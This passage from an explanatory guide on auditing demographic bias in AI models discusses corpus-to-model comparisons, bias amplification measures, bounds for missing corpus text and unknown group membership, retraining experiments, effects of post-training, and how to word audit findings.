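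They compared these shares with the behavior of CLIP models, which score how well an image fits a text, and Stable Diffusion models, which generate images from a text. In the main tests, a straight line fitted to the data explained 57 to 71 percent of the word-to-word variation in CLIP's gender bias, depending on the test images. For Stable Diffusion, it explained 63 to 64 percent. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words occurred with people who were not white.

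Girrbach and colleagues summarize this as predicting "60–70% of gender bias". The figure is an R², which measures how closely the points follow a line, not what share of the bias the data caused. Suppose women appear in 40, 50 and 60 percent of the training images for three words, and in 20, 50 and 80 percent of the images a model generates for them. The R² is 1, although the model has tripled the imbalance for two of the words. It would also be 1 if the model added 20 points to each word's training percentage. A high R² therefore shows that the data predicts which words lean more toward women, but it doesn't show whether the model exaggerates the difference.

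The Stable Diffusion comparison also relies on a substitute for the real training data. Those models were trained on parts of LAION-5B, which Girrbach and colleagues assume is similar to the smaller collection they studied. An auditor of a text corpus can copy the study's design but should not expect the same percentages. In captioned images, the gender comes from the picture and the word paired with it comes from the caption. A language model learns both from text, where a pronoun may be several sentences away from the occupation it is linked to.

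Comparable evidence from text exists for facts, though not for stereotypes. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 25 kinds of fact, such as which city is a country's capital. For each kind, they tested whether a single simple formula could convert a model's internal representation of the first term in each pair into that of the second, such as "France" into "Paris". The formula's success correlated strongly (r = 0.82) with how often the paired terms occurred together in the training text. In OLMo-7B, such a formula consistently worked once the pairs for a kind of fact had occurred together about 1,000 times on average, whether they reached that number early or late in training.

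This makes it more plausible that counts of demographic associations matter too. But Merullo and colleagues left out associations such as the one between pilots and men, because "pilot" does not lead to "man" the way "France" leads to "Paris". Their threshold of 1,000 should not be used to decide whether a stereotype is common enough for a model to learn.

### Comparing the right text with the right prompts

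A model amplifies a bias if its output is more one-sided than its training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measured this for 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion. If T is the percentage of women in the training images for an occupation and G is the percentage in the generated images, then

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

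If women make up 25 percent of the engineers in the training images and 10 percent of those in the generated images, the shares are 25 and 40 points away from an even split, so the amplification is 15 points. The formula suits occupations that skew toward the same gender in both sets, so the researchers excluded those that did not.

The first estimate of amplification averaged 12.57 points. The prompts were short and did not mention gender, while nearly 60 percent of the training captions mentioned it. Most of the amplification disappeared when the comparison used training captions more like the prompts.

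| Training images and prompts compared | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation, short prompts | 12.57 points |
| Only captions that do not state a gender, short prompts | 8.66 points |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Captions most similar to the prompts that do not state a gender | 4.35 points |
| The training captions themselves used as prompts | 0.68 points |

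The last figure makes the model look better than it should, because a caption about a "female mechanic" specifies which gender to draw. A fairer estimate is the amplification among training captions that did not state a gender, which was 2.05 points.

Captions that include gender matter so much because writers mention it more often when it is unexpected. In the training data, they mentioned it for 68 percent of female mechanics but only 30 percent of male ones. If 100 of 1,000 mechanics are women, the captions that omit gender cover 32 women and 630 men. Women are then 10 percent of all the mechanics but less than 5 percent of those in captions that resemble a neutral prompt. A model that drew women 5 percent of the time would seem to halve their share, although it would almost exactly reproduce the most relevant part of its data.

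The same thing can happen in a text corpus, since people write "male nurse" more often than "female nurse". An auditor should therefore choose passages that resemble the prompts, and should use several prompts because wording can change the result. Seshadri and colleagues got mostly men when they asked an image model for a portrait photo of an attorney, and mostly women when they asked for a photo of an attorney at work.

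### When some of the text is missing

Suppose that, of the nurses a language model refers to as "she" or "he", 75 percent are "she". An auditor has counted the same pronouns in the available part of the corpus, and 70 percent are "she". That part contains 80 percent of the corpus's mentions of nurses. The model appears to amplify the association between nurses and "she" by five percentage points.

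"She" could account for anywhere from none to all of the pronouns in the unseen mentions. By the bounds formula for unexamined text, its share in the whole corpus is therefore between 0.8 × 70 = 56 percent and 56 + 20 = 76 percent. The model's share could be anywhere from 19 points above the corpus's to one point below it, so the auditor cannot establish that the model amplifies the bias in its corpus.

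The coverage figure has to be a share of the mentions of nurses, not of documents or tokens. A collection of medical memoirs could make up 2 percent of a corpus and contain a fifth of its mentions of nurses. If the auditor cannot estimate how many mentions are missing, the 80 percent figure has no basis and the range could be wider.

The auditor can also work out what the missing text would have to contain for the corpus to match the model. In this case, 95 percent of the unseen pronouns would have to be "she". That is possible if the missing text consists mostly of old novels, though it may seem unlikely. A sample would be better evidence. If the developer let the auditor read 100 random unseen mentions and 80 had "she", the share in all unseen mentions would probably be between 71 and 87 percent, and the share in the whole corpus between 70 and 73 percent.

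The model's figure has a margin of error too. If it comes from 1,000 responses, the margin is about 2.7 points either way, so the true figure could be as low as 72 percent, and the ranges would still overlap. With 10,000 responses, the margin falls below one point and the ranges no longer overlap.

Even then, the result could reverse when the auditor matches the text to the prompts. Suppose that writers state the gender of 40 percent of male nurses and 5 percent of female nurses. Of every 1,000 mentions in the available text, 700 are of women and 300 of men. Removing the passages that state a gender leaves 665 mentions of women and 180 of men, so women's share rises from 70 to 79 percent. A model that writes "she" 75 percent of the time is then slightly less one-sided than the matched text, although it is more one-sided than the available text as a whole.

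### When the group is unknown

Auditors face a similar problem when they have all the text but do not know who belongs to which group. Researchers have studied this in lending, where a regulator may want to know whether a bank treats Black and white applicants differently but has no record of their race. In 2019, Jiahao Chen, Nathan Kallus and colleagues examined the common practice of guessing race from surnames or addresses. In mortgage application data, assigning people to a group whenever their estimated probability of belonging to it passed a threshold generally exaggerated the gap between groups, and the amount of exaggeration depended heavily on the threshold. Weighting people by their probabilities instead tended to understate the gap.

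In 2022, Kallus, Mao and Zhou showed that the difficulty remains even if the probabilities are perfect. One dataset may show how race relates to surnames and another how surnames relate to loan decisions, but the two together usually do not determine how race relates to loan decisions. A researcher can still use them to calculate the range of possible answers.

The same reasoning applies to text. If b is the share of people with a surname who are Black and n is the share of passages about people with that surname that are negative, the share of passages that are both about a Black person and negative is at least the larger of zero and b + n − 1, and at most the smaller of b and n. Dividing these bounds by b gives the range for the share of passages about Black people with that surname that are negative. Suppose that 30 percent of the passages are negative for each of the surnames Smith and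 Washington, and that the share of people with each surname who are Black matches the 2010 census.

| Surname | Share who are Black | Possible share of negative passages among those about Black people |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 23% | 0% to 100% |
| Washington | 88% | 20% to 34% |

The data cannot show how writers describe Black people named Smith. Most people named Washington are Black, so the data gives a useful range for how often writers describe Black people with that name negatively. But if a model's passages about Black people named Washington are negative 32 percent of the time, the auditor still could not tell whether the model is harsher than its corpus. The auditor can avoid this problem with a simpler comparison of how the corpus and the model each describe people named Washington, without assigning a race to anyone.

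### Changing the text and training again

To find out whether text causes a bias, researchers have to change the text, train a model on it, and compare that model with one trained on the unchanged text. Most researchers can't afford to pretrain a large model twice, so the evidence comes from small models or from further training of existing ones.

Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, pretrained small models on a corpus of about 100 million words. Words for men made up 2.07 percent of the corpus and words for women 1.03 percent. For every sentence with a gendered word, they added a copy with the gender swapped, a technique called counterfactual data augmentation. This made the corpus about 59 percent larger. Since the extra text alone might affect a model, they also trained one on the original corpus plus as many randomly repeated sentences as there were swapped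 copies.

The swapped sentences clearly reduced the models' preference for stereotypical sentences over their opposites. The repeated sentences had only a small effect. This is good evidence that the content of a pretraining corpus can cause bias, because the researchers kept the model's design the same and checked for the effect of adding text. It does not show which content was responsible, since swapping genders changes how often the text mentions women and men as well as the occupations and traits that appear with them.

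These models also differ greatly from current ones. They resemble BERT, which fills in missing words and does not hold conversations, and they trained on a tiny fraction of the text used to train a large model. Trhlik and colleagues argue that results from such models carry over to BERT, because one of their small models responded very similarly to BERT when they applied other debiasing methods. But that comparison covered only a few methods, all of which start from a pretrained model. The main advantage of the small models is that an experiment takes just over 30 hours of GPU time, compared with 500 for BERT.

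Changing the whole corpus can also change a model's biases, though an auditor could not always predict how. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) compares models trained on HC4, a healthcare corpus of 89 billion tokens, with models trained on general web text. The HC4 models recommended opioids too often for some groups, including American Indian and Middle Eastern patients, and too rarely for elderly patients. Models trained on web text had different patterns. The corpora differ in so many ways that the comparison cannot identify the passages responsible, and the patterns also varied with model design.

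Görge and colleagues tested whether cleaner text can correct a model already trained on uncleaned text. They removed strong gender stereotypes from a dataset, added sentences with swapped genders, and fine-tuned three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the result. They also fine-tuned the same models on unedited text, a check that many earlier studies omitted. The table gives the results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B. The percentages in the last two columns are derived from the published representation scores.

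| Further training | RedditBias (0 is best) | BBQ (0 is best) | CrowS-Pairs (50% is best) | Male completions for stereotypically male jobs | Female completions for stereotypically female jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4.75 | 0.112 | 64.1% | 79% | 71% |
| Unedited text | −1.16 | 0.016 | 60.3% | 80% | 60% |
| Edited text | −1.55 | 0.077 | 62.5% | 53% | 74% |

Fine-tuning on the edited text reduced bias on all three standard benchmarks, but fine-tuning on the unedited text reduced it more on each, so the improvement probably came from the fine-tuning itself. Results for the other models were also mixed.

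The last two columns come from a simple test in which the model completes sentences about people's jobs. They do show an effect of the editing, but the editing did not remove stereotypes in general. The share of men in stereotypically male jobs fell to 53 percent, while training on unedited text left it almost unchanged. But the share of women in stereotypically female jobs rose to 74 percent, compared with 60 percent after training on unedited text. Görge and colleagues had added swapped sentences only for the underrepresented group, women, so the model wrote about women more often in both kinds of job.

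The fine-tuning data contained only 18.7 million tokens, while Llama 3 models were trained on about 15 trillion, some 800,000 times as many. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what the same edits would do in a pretraining corpus. Udagawa and colleagues propose regard balancing, but it would need a similar three-way comparison before anyone could conclude that it makes a model less biased.

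### What later training changes

Some researchers and developers think pretraining text matters less than the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and respond in ways people prefer. If they are right, a corpus audit may describe the model only as it was before that later training, not the version people use.

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, tested this with Olmo 3, whose developer releases a copy of the model from each stage of training. They asked the 7-billion-parameter version for stories about people in 15 occupations without specifying gender, then used another model to identify the person's gender in each story.

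| Stage of training | Odds of a female character, relative to the pretrained model | Share of women if the pretrained model's share were 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1 | 50% |
| Fine-tuning on example responses | 2.31 | 70% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse responses | 2.77 | 73% |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 3.14 | 76% |

The pretraining corpus cannot explain changes that happened after pretraining, and simple counts from the fine-tuning data do not explain them either. The fine-tuning data has only 7.7 percent more female than male words, and most of the 15 occupations appear in it mainly with men. An auditor who counted those mentions would have predicted a shift toward men.

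The first step in the table probably reflects a change of prompt as well as training. The pretrained model could not follow instructions, so Gadhia and colleagues gave it the opening of a first-person story to continue, but they instructed the later versions to write a story about someone. Seshadri and colleagues' results show that changing the prompt can have a large effect by itself. The three later versions all received the same kind of prompt, and the odds rose by a factor of only about 1.4 between the first and last of them.

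Later training changed the overall share of women more than it changed which occupations the model associated with them. Gadhia and colleagues found that the pretrained model's occupational stereotypes persisted through every stage. They also cite a 2026 study by Thaler and colleagues, who traced associations between gender and occupation from the Dolma corpus into an earlier OLMo model. Instruction tuning partly evened out the representation of women and men in that model but preserved the stereotypes.

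Chen and colleagues found something similar for diseases. Every alignment method they tested on the largest Llama 2 model increased its preference for women over men in English. Fine-tuning on example responses or preference data left the order of racial groups largely unchanged, but the order differed more in the chat version, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They suspect that the pretraining mixture matters more than later training, partly because alignment changed the models' answers mostly in the language of the alignment data.

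On this evidence, the skeptics are right that a count from the pretraining corpus is a poor guide to how often a finished model will write about women. It may be a better guide to whether the model will associate women with nursing more than with engineering. The evidence covers few models and mostly concerns gender, so the same may not hold for religion or disability. Researchers could test the corpus's influence directly by pretraining one model on the original text and another on an edited version, then putting copies of each through two kinds of later training. This would separate the effect of the corpus from that of the later training and show whether one changes the other.

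### How to word a finding

Saying that a model "inherited", "absorbed" or "learned" a bias from its corpus is a causal claim, and most audits cannot support it. The table uses the example of nurses to show what each kind of evidence can support.

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| Counts from part of the corpus | "In the text we examined, 70 percent of the pronouns for nurses are 'she'. In the whole corpus, the share is between 56 and 76 percent." |
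| Counts from public text that resembles a withheld corpus | "Public text of this kind usually calls nurses 'she'. We do not know whether the training text does." |
| Tests of the model alone | "In response to these prompts, the model wrote 'she' for 75 percent of nurses." |
| A match between corpus and model for one or two groups | "The corpus and the model both associate nurses with women." |
| A match across many occupations | "Occupations that appear more often with women in the corpus also tend to do so in the model's output." |
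| A model result above the whole range for the corpus, with matching passages and prompts | "For these prompts, the model associates nurses with women more strongly than its corpus does." |
| Fine-tuning on edited text, compared with fine-tuning on unedited text | "Further training on the edited text weakened this model's association between nurses and women." |
| Pretraining on edited text, compared with pretraining on unedited text | "Editing the corpus in this way weakened the association in models of this size and design." |
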